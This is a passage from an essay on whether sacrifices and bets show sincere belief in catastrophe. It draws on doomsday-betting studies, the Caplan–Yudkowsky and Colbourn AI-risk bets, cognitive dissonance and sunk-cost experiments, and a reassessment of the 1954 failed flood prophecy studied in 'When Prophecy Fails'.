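A more direct way to measure how strongly someone expects the world to end by a certain date is to offer her money payable before and after that date. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered prizes of varying amounts, payable before and after May 21, 2011, to followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping, who expected the world to end that day.

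Suppose a follower can have $10 before the predicted end of the world or $200 after it (these sums are invented). If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will end, the later prize is worth about $100 to her, so she should wait. If she takes the $10, and would normally be happy to wait a few weeks for a larger sum, then (1 − *p*) × $200 must be less than $10, where *p* is the probability she gives to the world ending. That puts *p* above 95%. If she still takes the $10 when the later prize is $1,000, *p* is above 99%. By raising the later prize, an experimenter can find the amount at which she chooses to wait, or discover that she never does.

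A person might also take the early money because she is impatient or doubts that a stranger will come back to pay her. A comparison group helps to test these explanations. People who don't expect the world to end on the predicted day may be just as impatient or suspicious, so if they are willing to wait and the followers aren't, the prophecy is the most likely reason.

Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as a "demand for beliefs", following the logic of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that belief in God is prudent because an infinite reward if God exists outweighs any finite loss if he doesn't. On this view, a person may hold a belief partly for the benefit she expects from it, and a high enough price might make her act against it, just as it might stop her buying a coat. The experimenters can set that price by attaching money to a claim that will prove true or false on a known date.

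The followers' choices suggested that they sincerely held an extreme belief, and changing the price had little effect on what they chose. They had backed their prediction with real choices, but the world did not end on May 21.

The experiment isolates belief much better than a resignation from an AI company does, because it leaves far fewer other explanations for the choice. A follower couldn't make the end of the world any less likely by taking the early prize, so neither her hopes of influence nor the value she placed on preventing it should have affected her choice. She may still have had some personal reward at stake, since asking for money payable on a day she had told everyone would never come might have felt like a betrayal of her faith, or just embarrassing.

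### How to bet on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to someone who expects it, because if she wins there will be nobody to pay her and nothing to buy. The solution is for the doubter to pay first, so that she can use the money before the extinction she expects. If the world survives, she returns the money with interest, plus what *Betting on bad futures* calls a penalty for being wrong.

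The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heirs if they inherit more than $200 from him.

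The terms imply a minimum credence for anyone who accepts them purely for the money. Let *q* be the believer's credence that the world will end within the 13 years, and let *i* be the yearly rate, after inflation, at which he discounts future money. The expected cost of repayment in today's money is (1 − *q*) × $200 / (1 + *i*)^13. He comes out ahead if this is less than the $100 he receives, that is, if *q* is greater than 1 − (1 + *i*)^13 / 2.

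| Yearly preference for money now, after inflation | Credence above which the bet is worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

This calculation doesn't include *r* or *V*. A resignation depends on a person's credence, his hopes of influence and how much he cares, whereas a bet like this depends mainly on his credence and his impatience. The bet also has a deadline and an agreed test of who won, which few catastrophe estimates have. And because the two sides can haggle over the repayment, they can in principle find the largest one the believer would accept.

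But the last row of the table shows a weakness. Someone impatient enough to pay 5.5% a year for a loan would accept the bet even if he thought the world was perfectly safe. Caplan describes it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. In a comment on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

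Sumner's question leads to the conclusion that a believer who can borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation should prefer a bank loan to the bet, however certain he is of doom, because the end of the world would cancel both. A believer who takes the bet either can't get a cheaper loan or wants something besides the money.

Yudkowsky proposed his bet with Caplan half in jest, to exploit Caplan's winning streak on behalf of the world. He explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning all of his. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". So the most famous bet on an AI apocalypse is very weak evidence of what he believes about the risk.

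### Trust, loans and small stakes

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet that followed in 2024. Colbourn, an investor, supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The other bettor, who put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, gave PauseAI €10,000. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to the other bettor or an organisation he chooses.

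Ignoring any preference for having money sooner, Colbourn breaks even if he has a 50% chance of never having to repay. That is close to the credence he gave during the discussion, which is some evidence that he meant it. But the debt doubles in about three years and eight months, which is roughly 21% interest a year after inflation. One critic told him that he could instead borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back only about €15,000.

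Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral. He also said that his main motive was to show how serious he was, and that €10,000 would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than twice as much in 2028.

If Colbourn hopes that a donation or a public gesture will reduce the risk, his willingness to bet depends on *r* and *V*, as a decision to resign does, even though the bet was supposed to remove those variables. Another commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgement about probabilities while expecting to lose money on it and hoping to make up the loss in publicity. That seems right as a point about evidence, although Colbourn was open about his motives, and he expected his investments to more than double in the same period.

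The doubter has to trust the believer to pay. The donor estimated that he could have earned 5% a year in the stock market, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by the repayment date. Since Colbourn owed him €20,000, he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment to make the bet worthwhile. He expected 90%, and he thought extinction so unlikely that almost all of the missing 10% was doubt about whether he would be paid. A more suspicious person who was equally sure that the world would survive might have refused, so a refusal to bet doesn't show that a doubter is secretly worried.

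Collateral would reduce distrust, but it tends to defeat the purpose, because a believer who has to lock up the €20,000 until the deadline gets €10,000 to spend and loses the use of twice as much. Colbourn looked into using his house as security and heard that the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He preferred to offer his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved. Someone completely certain that the world would end would have little reason to protect his reputation beyond that date, so a believer is easiest to trust when he has some doubt.

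Small bets avoid most of these difficulties, but they are weaker evidence of sincerity. One of Caplan's readers noted that $100 is trivial next to a professional's income over 13 years, and another thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember to settle. Colbourn said he would bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house to pay if he lost. An offer of that size is much better evidence that he is serious, though it still doesn't separate his credence from his hopes of influence.

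*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet like the one Caplan made with Yudkowsky. The believer, Colbourn, received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, compared with 13 in Yudkowsky's bet, so the offer is considerably worse for the believer unless he thinks the danger has become more imminent. Caplan expects believers to think so, because AI has advanced faster than most people predicted.

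Caplan also says that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He argues that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who claims to be certain, but much less so to someone who puts the risk at 30% and so would have a 70% chance of surviving, ruined by the debt. A second holiday is also usually less valuable than the first, while bankruptcy can wreck decades. And a believer who wants to prevent the catastrophe may need good credit and a reputation for good judgment.

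Tyler Cowen, another economist, has asked why believers don't act on their view in financial markets. One common answer, according to *Betting on AI risk*, is that they bought shares in the chip maker Nvidia and got rich. But an investor who expected AI to be enormously profitable and perfectly safe would have bought the same shares.

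## How a sacrifice can strengthen the belief behind it

A resignation or a bet is evidence of what someone believed at the time. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that living with the choice afterwards can change what she believes.

### From a loss to a higher estimate

The idea comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory of *cognitive dissonance* in 1957. For a researcher who has left an AI company to campaign for stricter rules, the process would go like this:

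1. She gives up $1 million, and does so freely, so she can't blame anyone else for the loss.
2. A year later the campaign has gone badly, and it occurs to her that she may have lost the money for nothing.
3. That thought clashes with her picture of herself as a sensible person, which is unpleasant.
4. She changes whichever thought gives way most easily.

The thought that gives way need not be her credence in catastrophe, because her decision also depended on how much of the risk she hoped to remove, how much she valued preventing the catastrophe and what she gained personally. Suppose she started with the same invented numbers as the colleague in the earlier example: a credence of 5%, a hope of removing 20 millionths of the risk and a value of $1 trillion on prevention, which together just justified giving up $1 million. She now suspects that her campaign will remove only 10 millionths of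 the risk, so she gave up $1 million for $500,000 worth of safety. Any one of these changes of mind would make the decision look sensible again:

- She raises her credence in catastrophe from 5% to 10%.
- She decides that preventing it is worth $2 trillion.
- She finds that a clear conscience is worth $500,000 to her.
- She tells herself that the shares would never have fetched more than $500,000.
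- She talks herself back into her original hopes for the campaign.

Only the first raises her catastrophe estimate. The theory doesn't specify which thought will change, but presumably it is one she can change without contradicting the facts. She can look up what the company's shares are worth, but she can't look up whether 10% is wrong. She could therefore plausibly change her catastrophe estimate, although the value of her conscience is at least as hard to check.

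### Saying something false for a dollar

In the best-known test of the theory, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male students at Stanford do boring tasks for an hour. The students spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, then another half hour repeatedly giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn each. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant was away, and asked them to tell the next participant, a young woman who was actually working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. He offered some of these students $1 to do this and others $20, which was a lot of money at the time.

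Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to be conducting a separate survey for the psychology department, asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Students who had not lied gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different, but those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by proposing that dissonance depends on the thoughts that conflict with what a person has done, as a share of all the thoughts that conflict with it or support it. Suppose, using invented weights, that knowing the tasks were dull has a weight of 3 against lying, while $1 has a weight of 1 in favor and $20 has a weight of 9. The conflicting share is then 3/4 for the student paid $1 and 3/12 for the student paid $20. The first student has much more discomfort to get rid of, and he can do it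 by deciding that turning pegs was quite interesting.

A rival explanation is that the students paid $1 tried harder to persuade the woman and so persuaded themselves. But the experimenters had secretly recorded the conversations, and raters who didn't know how much each student had been paid found the students paid $20 slightly more persuasive, if anything.

The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The experimenters discarded the data of 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, which left only 20 in each group. Five of the 11 had been suspicious of the payment. But two in the $1 group had told the woman the truth, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. Such students were probably the least likely to talk themselves into enjoying the tasks, so leaving them out would have raised the $1 group's average.

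Low pay does not necessarily make the staff of charities and campaign groups believe more fervently in their cause. The students were saying something they thought was false, while a campaigner on a small salary is usually saying what she already thinks. Her dissonance would have to come from somewhere else, such as a suspicion that her work is useless. The theory does predict that low pay makes this suspicion harder to live with, because she can't tell herself that she is there for the money. If she has no doubts, low pay should make little difference.

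She may also have reasons for staying that the students lacked, such as good friends at the office, and these would reduce dissonance as the $20 did. And the experimenters decided which students got $1, whereas campaigners choose their jobs. If low-paid campaigners are unusually convinced, it may be because only people who were already convinced applied.

The experiment more closely resembles the case of someone who stays at an AI company and tells people its products are safe while privately thinking them dangerous. If his salary is very large, he can explain his behavior by the money and go on worrying about the products. A colleague on modest pay would feel more pressure to decide that the products are safe. The large salary could still bias him in the ordinary way, by giving him a stake in the company's success, but dissonance would not explain that bias well.

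### Suffering to join a group

Giving up shares is more like going through an ordeal to join a club. People who have suffered to get into a group often think highly of it. Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, pointed out that this could happen even if the suffering had no effect, because only people who badly want to belong will put up with a painful initiation. Members of such a club would therefore like it more than members of a club that anyone can join.

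To rule out that explanation, they recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex and randomly assigned them to three conditions. A third had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading 12 obscene words and two vivid sex scenes aloud to the experimenter. Another third read five milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting", and the rest joined without a test. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group. She was actually hearing a recording of three students mumbling and contradicting themselves about the sexual behaviour of animals. The experimenters had made the discussion as dull as they could.

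The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15, for a maximum total of 255. Those who had taken the harsh test gave an average total of 195.3, compared with 171.1 after the mild test and 166.7 after no test. Because the researchers had assigned the women to these groups at random, greater enthusiasm for joining can't easily explain the difference. Psychologists call this *effort justification*, which means valuing something more because one suffered or paid for it.

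Gerard and Mathewson repeated the experiment with changes and extra conditions in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) to rule out other explanations of the result. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half of them a reward for completing it. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward. Dissonance theory predicts that a reward will matter, because it gives people another reason for having gone through the ordeal.

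The evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. Scholars have often claimed that hazing, in which fraternities humiliate and exhaust their new members, creates solidarity or commitment. Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, describe the rigorous, direct evidence for such claims as minimal. The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports that hazing does not predict greater solidarity across fraternities.

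The women in the original experiment were also judging whether a group was any good. Someone can decide that a discussion about animals was interesting without becoming more confident that the speakers' claims were true. Similarly, a researcher who gave up her shares might come to admire the AI safety movement, or her colleagues in it, while her credence in catastrophe stayed at 10%.

### The 2024 replication

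After the 1960s, researchers who studied people arguing against their own opinions mostly varied how much choice they gave people rather than how much they paid them. They reasoned that someone who feels free to refuse has no excuse for complying, just as $1 was no excuse for lying. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) tested this version with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, and was the largest dissonance study up to then.

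They based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group. Students who felt free to refuse changed their opinions more than students who did not, by 2.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ). Differences in social psychology are typically less than half a standard deviation.

In the new study, experimenters had most students write arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. They reminded some of these students that they could refuse and simply told others to begin. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, wrote about other topics. Most laboratories asked students for their opinion of the policy both at least a week before the writing and right after it. Both scales in the table run from 1 to 9.

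| What the students did | How free they felt to refuse | Earlier support for the policy | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, with no reminder | 4.44 | 1.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, with a reminder | 6.91 | 1.62 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Arguing for the policy changed their opinions by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with writing about something else.

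Dissonance could still explain that smaller effect, since Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency, and students who had argued against their own opinion did report feeling more conflicted. But the most uncomfortable of them ended up liking the policy least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by spending five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues think dissonance explains the discomfort better, but they accept that their experiment can't rule out self-persuasion.

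The replies mostly concern whether the students without a reminder had really felt forced. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that these students' average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they should have felt dissonance as well, and the two groups would come out alike. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer the replies in detail in *When Replication Fails*. They looked at 61 earlier studies that had measured the feeling of choice and found nine in which the "unfree" group had felt even freer than these students. The researchers in all nine had still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

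Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer also changed their opinions more. The theory predicts this, but people with strong opinions may resent the task and also keep their opinions, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that a short, unrelated task at the start might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people in ordinary life have nearly always just been doing something else, so an effect that fragile would rarely occur.

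They don't claim to have disproved the theory. Their more damaging criticism is of the studies that were supposed to have established it. They collected 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Detecting a typical-sized effect in social psychology would take about 86 per group, which none of the experiments had. None had registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, either. Small experiments miss most real effects of ordinary size, so a long run of successes probably means that the failures went unpublished.

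The replication does not directly test the $1 result, because it varied choice instead of pay. It is even further from testing effort justification, because a student who argues for higher fees is acting against his opinion, while a researcher who resigns over a danger is acting on hers, and her discomfort would come from what she gave up.

Compulsory military service provides evidence about heavier sacrifices. According to *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, quasi-experimental studies of conscription (which compare similar people who did and did not have to serve) don't find the change in attitudes that dissonance theory predicts. The preprint also draws on archival research into the failed prophecy that made the theory famous. The standard account of that episode has been in dispute since Kelly (2025) published *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*.

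The theory has trouble explaining both the conscripts and the 2024 replication. If conscripts kept their attitudes because they had no choice and so nothing to justify, choice should have mattered in the replication, and it didn't. If choice is inessential, the conscripts should have changed their attitudes. A defender can reply that the replication failed to make anyone feel forced. That is possible, but the theory then rests on the small experiments again. Self-persuasion explains both findings more easily, because the students had to think up arguments and conscripts generally don't.

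A researcher who resigns to warn about a risk thinks up arguments for her view, often for years, as she writes articles, testifies to politicians and answers sceptics on podcasts. If she becomes more confident after she leaves, this work may explain the change better than the shares she gave up. A campaigner who never gave up anything could become more confident in the same way.

### Carrying on without believing more

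The *sunk-cost effect* is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it and can't recover. It is easy to mistake for a strengthened belief. *Sunk cost fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of someone who drives for hours through a blizzard to a concert because she has already paid $20 for the ticket. She may still know that she would have a better evening at home.

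Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found the sunk cost effect among theatre season-ticket holders. Those who had paid more went to more plays over the next six months. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to a desire not to appear wasteful, which people can have without thinking the plays were better.

In questionnaires, however, they also found that people who had already put money into a project gave it a higher chance of succeeding. People might therefore carry on because they have become too optimistic. Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested this by telling half their participants the project's exact chance of success, which left little room for wishful thinking. These participants were still more willing to continue if money had already gone into the project, so the effect can occur without an inflated estimate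 of success. The encyclopedia entry also cites research that found sensitivity to sunk costs in rats and mice, which are unlikely to be motivated by concern for their reputations.

A campaigner's persistence is therefore ambiguous. She might keep warning of catastrophe for ten years because she is as worried as ever, or because stopping would mean admitting that she had wasted $1 million. In the second case, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe could have fallen from 30% to 5% without any change in her daily work. Observers would probably take her persistence as a further sign of conviction.

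### Would it raise an estimate of catastrophe?

Most of these experiments measured how much people liked something or whether they kept going. Participants sat through a few minutes of embarrassment or an hour of boredom, or paid for some tickets, and apart from the theatre study, the psychologists mostly measured the result in the same session. A researcher estimating the chance of human extinction two years after giving up most of her wealth is in a very different situation.

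Festinger saw that the theory might apply to predictions. His article *Cognitive Dissonance* lists a study on preparatory action and belief in the probable occurrence of future events. The AI researchers' case is similar. Someone who has gone to great trouble to prepare for an event would look foolish if it never came, so according to dissonance theory, she would tend to think it more likely.

In the sunk-cost questionnaires, people estimated the probability that a project would succeed. A campaigner's project is to prevent the catastrophe, so the same bias could make her more optimistic about the future. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% without an international treaty and zero with one, and that she gives the treaty a 20% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If she comes to think the treaty has a 50% chance after she has spent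 her savings on campaigning for it, her overall estimate falls to 15%, even though her estimate for a world without a treaty is still 30%.

A sacrifice could push a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe either up or down, depending on which thought she finds easiest to change. She could justify her loss by thinking that the danger is greater than she had supposed, or that she is doing more to reduce it. We can't predict from the experiments which she would choose.

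A bigger loss would not necessarily have a bigger effect. Dissonance theory suggests it should, because a loss of $1 million is harder to dismiss than a minute of embarrassment. But the employee who gave up the money also has two years to think, talk to people who disagree and read new research, whereas the women with the headphones had no time to reconsider. If she left the company partly because she prides herself on following the evidence, she may also find it more uncomfortable to catch herself exaggerating than to admit that she wasted the money.

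Suppose that AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure). An effect of 0.3 standard deviations, as in the 2024 replication, would then be 6 points. Nobody knows whether an effect on opinions about tuition fees carries over to estimates like these. If it did, a 6-point shift would be far too small to explain a rise from 10% to 30%, and it would matter much less than the differences between sincere researchers' estimates.

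### Which came first

If researchers who gave up income are more worried than those who stayed, their worry may have led them to make the sacrifice, or the sacrifice may have made them more worried. Aronson and Mills could separate these explanations by assigning women to initiations at random, but nobody can assign researchers at random to give up their shares.

The next best option would be to record people's credences before and after the decision, along with those of colleagues who stayed. The table shows average credences in three invented cases.

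| | Leavers, before | Leavers, after | Stayers, before | Stayers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry led to the sacrifice | 40% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| The sacrifice increased the worry | 15% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Some of each, plus alarming news | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% |

An observer who arrives afterwards sees 40% and 15% in every case, so can't tell the cases apart. The earlier figures would distinguish the first two. In the third, the leavers started out 15 points more worried than the stayers, and their figure then rose by 15 points. But the figure for the stayers, who gave up nothing, also rose by 5 points, presumably because of the news. The sacrifice therefore explains at most 10 points of the leavers' increase.

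In the 2024 replication, students in the comparison group, who had only written about other topics, still became 0.47 points more favourable to the policy, nearly half the rise among those who had argued for it. Without this group, the researchers would have estimated the effect of arguing for the policy at about twice its actual size.

Researchers who stayed are an imperfect comparison, because the same news may alarm people who were already thinking of leaving more than it alarms everyone else. A better comparison would be researchers who also resigned over the danger but lost little, perhaps because they owned few shares or had already sold them. If losing money strengthens belief, the credences of those who lost a fortune should rise more than theirs. Including some people who kept quiet after leaving would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of working as an advocate.

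Changes in share prices after people leave could provide another test. Suppose two researchers with the same credence resign from different companies, each giving up shares worth $500,000. A year later, one company's shares have tripled because of a lucky property deal, and the other's have not changed. The first researcher has lost $1 million more than she expected, so the extra loss can't be a sign of how worried she was when she resigned. If her credence then rises more than the other's, the loss is a likely cause. The price rise must be unrelated to AI progress, because a breakthrough in AI would give both researchers new evidence about the danger.

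The timing and setting of the questions would also matter. Someone may spend months building the case for leaving before she tells anyone, so a credence recorded in the week of her resignation could already include some self-justification. She should also give it in private to someone with no interest in her campaign, because a public campaigner has reasons to quote a high number regardless of what she believes. The Stanford students similarly gave their opinions to an interviewer from a separate survey.

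A listener without these data can still check what the person said before they were considering the sacrifice. If a researcher published an estimate of 30% three years before she thought of resigning, her loss could not have influenced it. If she said 10% then and says 30% now, the increase may be due to the loss, to three years of new evidence, or to both, and she should be able to say what that evidence was.

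## What failed prophecies did to people who had given up much

The losses in the laboratory experiments were small, and nothing happened to prove the participants wrong. Members of apocalyptic groups have given up jobs, savings and homes because of a prediction for a specific date, and then seen the date pass without the predicted event. If sacrifice strengthens belief, these people should show the effect most clearly, since they have the most to justify and clear evidence that they were wrong.

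### The flood that didn't come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, often by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she concluded from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife, Lillian.

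Leon Festinger, who was then developing the theory of cognitive dissonance, saw the group as a chance to watch a *disconfirmation*, an event that shows a prediction to be false. He joined it with two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, and several paid observers, all pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they argued that committed members would respond to the failure by trying harder to recruit others. Someone who has wrecked his career for a prophecy can't easily drop it, and he can't undo its failure. He can look for people who agree with him, though, and each new convert makes the belief seem a little more reasonable.

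They didn't expect this of every believer. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, list the five conditions they set:

1. The believers are deeply convinced, and the belief affects what they do.
2. They have committed themselves in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. The evidence that it failed is undeniable.
5. The believers have support from one another.

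Sacrifice, such as Laughead's loss of his job, falls under the second condition. The third and fourth conditions make the theory hard to apply to most warnings about AI, because estimates of catastrophe are hard to refute.

The group had turned away most reporters before the date. On December 20 members waited at Martin's house, having removed the metal from their clothes and practised a password for boarding. Martin sent them outside several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. This became known as the Christmas message. Members then contacted the newspapers themselves.

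Festinger and his colleagues took this sudden interest in publicity as the rise in recruiting they had predicted. A year later Festinger went further, writing that at least two people who had been mildly sceptical before the failure "now seemed completely and utterly convinced", as quoted in Bunk's *It’s One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*.

### Recruiting before the date, belief after it

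Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, checked this account against the UFO magazines of the time and Festinger's own papers, some of which had only recently become available. The 1956 book's claim that recruiting rose depends on there having been little of it beforehand, but Kelly found a good deal. In April 1954 Martin was already receiving messages that told her to spread the news. Other messages assigned Lillian to send copies to every flying saucer club she could reach, and Charles to organize publicity. In August Charles wrote to more than 50 editors and publishers. A UFO magazine printed his letter in September, along with a promise of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and printed a sequel in October, although the 1956 book says the letter apparently led to nothing. Martin also complained that the local police were following her because of her work with high school students.

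The book's treatment of two visitors is especially awkward. In early December a man came to sell cemetery lots to Martin, and she and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On December 18 an Air Force sergeant heard a similar explanation for about an hour and a half. Festinger and his colleagues placed the salesman's visit in the period when the group did little recruiting, but used the sergeant's to illustrate its recruiting technique.

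Kelly's evidence from December is weaker than his evidence from earlier in the year. Some of his best quotations come from December 18 and 19, when Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing" and the researchers saw Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants". By then the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so Festinger could say that the recruiting followed a disappointment. Kelly fairly objects that this lets the timeline shift to suit the theory, but the December notes remain ambiguous. The messages from April and the letters from August and September show that the group was recruiting months before that winter's disappointments, though not whether it recruited harder in the last week.

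Whatever increase there was didn't last. Marsh Ray, one of the paid observers, first visited on Christmas Day and saw no sign of recruiting. Kelly suggests, more simply, that people phoned the press because they were no longer busy preparing to leave the planet and wanted to answer the newspapers that were laughing at them.

The belief faded too. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She renamed herself Sister Thedra and went on teaching and channelling messages for decades. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message. In one interview she said her powers began with a miraculous cure after a car accident, and she didn't mention the flood.

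The theory predicted that she would promote the failed prophecy, and she had an audience that would probably have accepted it. Her silence therefore counts against the theory, even though it doesn't show what she privately thought.

The group's collapse is weaker evidence about what its members believed. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of being sent to a mental hospital, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter after someone accused Charles of insanity. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these troubles for the collapse, and they might well have broken up a group whose members still fully believed.

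### What the observers contributed

The researchers presented themselves as having interfered as little as they could, but Kelly found that Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favorite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had had a message for it. Another observer, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Kelly also reports that one of the paid observers had a sealed box of Martin's prophecies. *When Prophecy Fails* describes the person with the box as a believer unwilling to break the seal, which would be an example of faith surviving the failure.

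The fifth condition was support from other believers, and a good part of that support came from people who were pretending to believe. Discover reports that the group had perhaps 10 core members and about 20 sympathizers, with at least four investigators among them. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

On the night itself, Riecken pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed. When Martin produced a message to explain the failure, Riecken called it "pretty dense" and walked out, and she began to weep. He later came back and announced that all his doubts were gone. Martin brightened at once and started writing what became the Christmas message. Riecken had a large effect on the episode, and Kelly concludes that he drove all of it. But Martin had already offered one explanation before Riecken objected,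 so she would probably have found some way to explain the failure without him.

### "I can't afford to doubt"

Laughead had lost more than most of the group. Michigan State dismissed him shortly before the predicted flood for pressing Martin's teachings on people too aggressively. In the early hours of December 21, when no saucer had arrived, he said, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." A moment later he added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe."

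According to Riecken's notes, Laughead followed him out of the house. Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith, asked what he thought, and begged for his help. Laughead admitted that his own faith had troubled him in the past few months, and then made the speech. Riecken thanked him for giving him "just what I was looking for".

The quotation still has some value, even though Riecken prompted it by asking for reassurance. Nothing in the exchange as Kelly reports it suggests that Riecken asked about sacrifice. Laughead brought up his losses himself, as a reason not to doubt, which is decent evidence that he felt them as pressure to keep believing.

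It is much poorer evidence of how strongly he believed. He was comforting a man he took to be spiritually important while the group seemed to be falling apart, and people in that position tend to say they have no doubts whether or not they do. A man with no doubts would also have little reason to say that he couldn't afford them. And if he had been struggling with doubt for months, his sacrifices can't have done much to keep it away.

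The speech also does not show that his losses strengthened his belief. Michigan State had dismissed him once before he met Martin, for promoting his beliefs, and had later taken him back. He was evidently already willing to risk a job for an idea. Strong conviction could explain both why he lost the second job and why he kept believing after December 21.

Part of the speech points to a different process. Laughead compared himself to Jesus and said the newspapers were crucifying him, which he called "part of the pattern". If prophets always suffer, then suffering is a sign that one is on the right side. Someone who reasons like this can take every loss as evidence and grow more confident, even if he feels no discomfort about having wasted his life.

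In 1955 Laughead told the same UFO magazine as Martin that maybe it was their spirits that had been lifted. Lillian published an article that February about symbols in alien footprints that didn't mention the flood. In May the couple waited for another saucer, which a different psychic had predicted, and they later studied alien messages in Latin America with Martin. Kelly found no formal recantation by either of them and no attempt to spread the failed prophecy again. So Laughead, who had said he couldn't afford to doubt, seems to have given up the prophecy within about a year while keeping the broader beliefs he had held before he met Martin.

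### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow. He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He agreed that the study had ethical problems, but didn't think they damaged the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think.

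Much of this disagreement is over which belief had to survive. Kelly counts only the prophecy and the Christmas message, and says that Festinger and his colleagues used the same standard. One of their historical examples was the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844. When he didn't, the psychologists took this to refute the Millerites, not Christianity. This is a good defense of Kelly's reading of the book. But three people who had given up much for their belief in alien messages kept believing in them, which matters for understanding how people cope with such a mistake. It is hard to tell whether their commitment deepened or only continued, since the Laugheads had been promoting UFOs before they heard of the flood.

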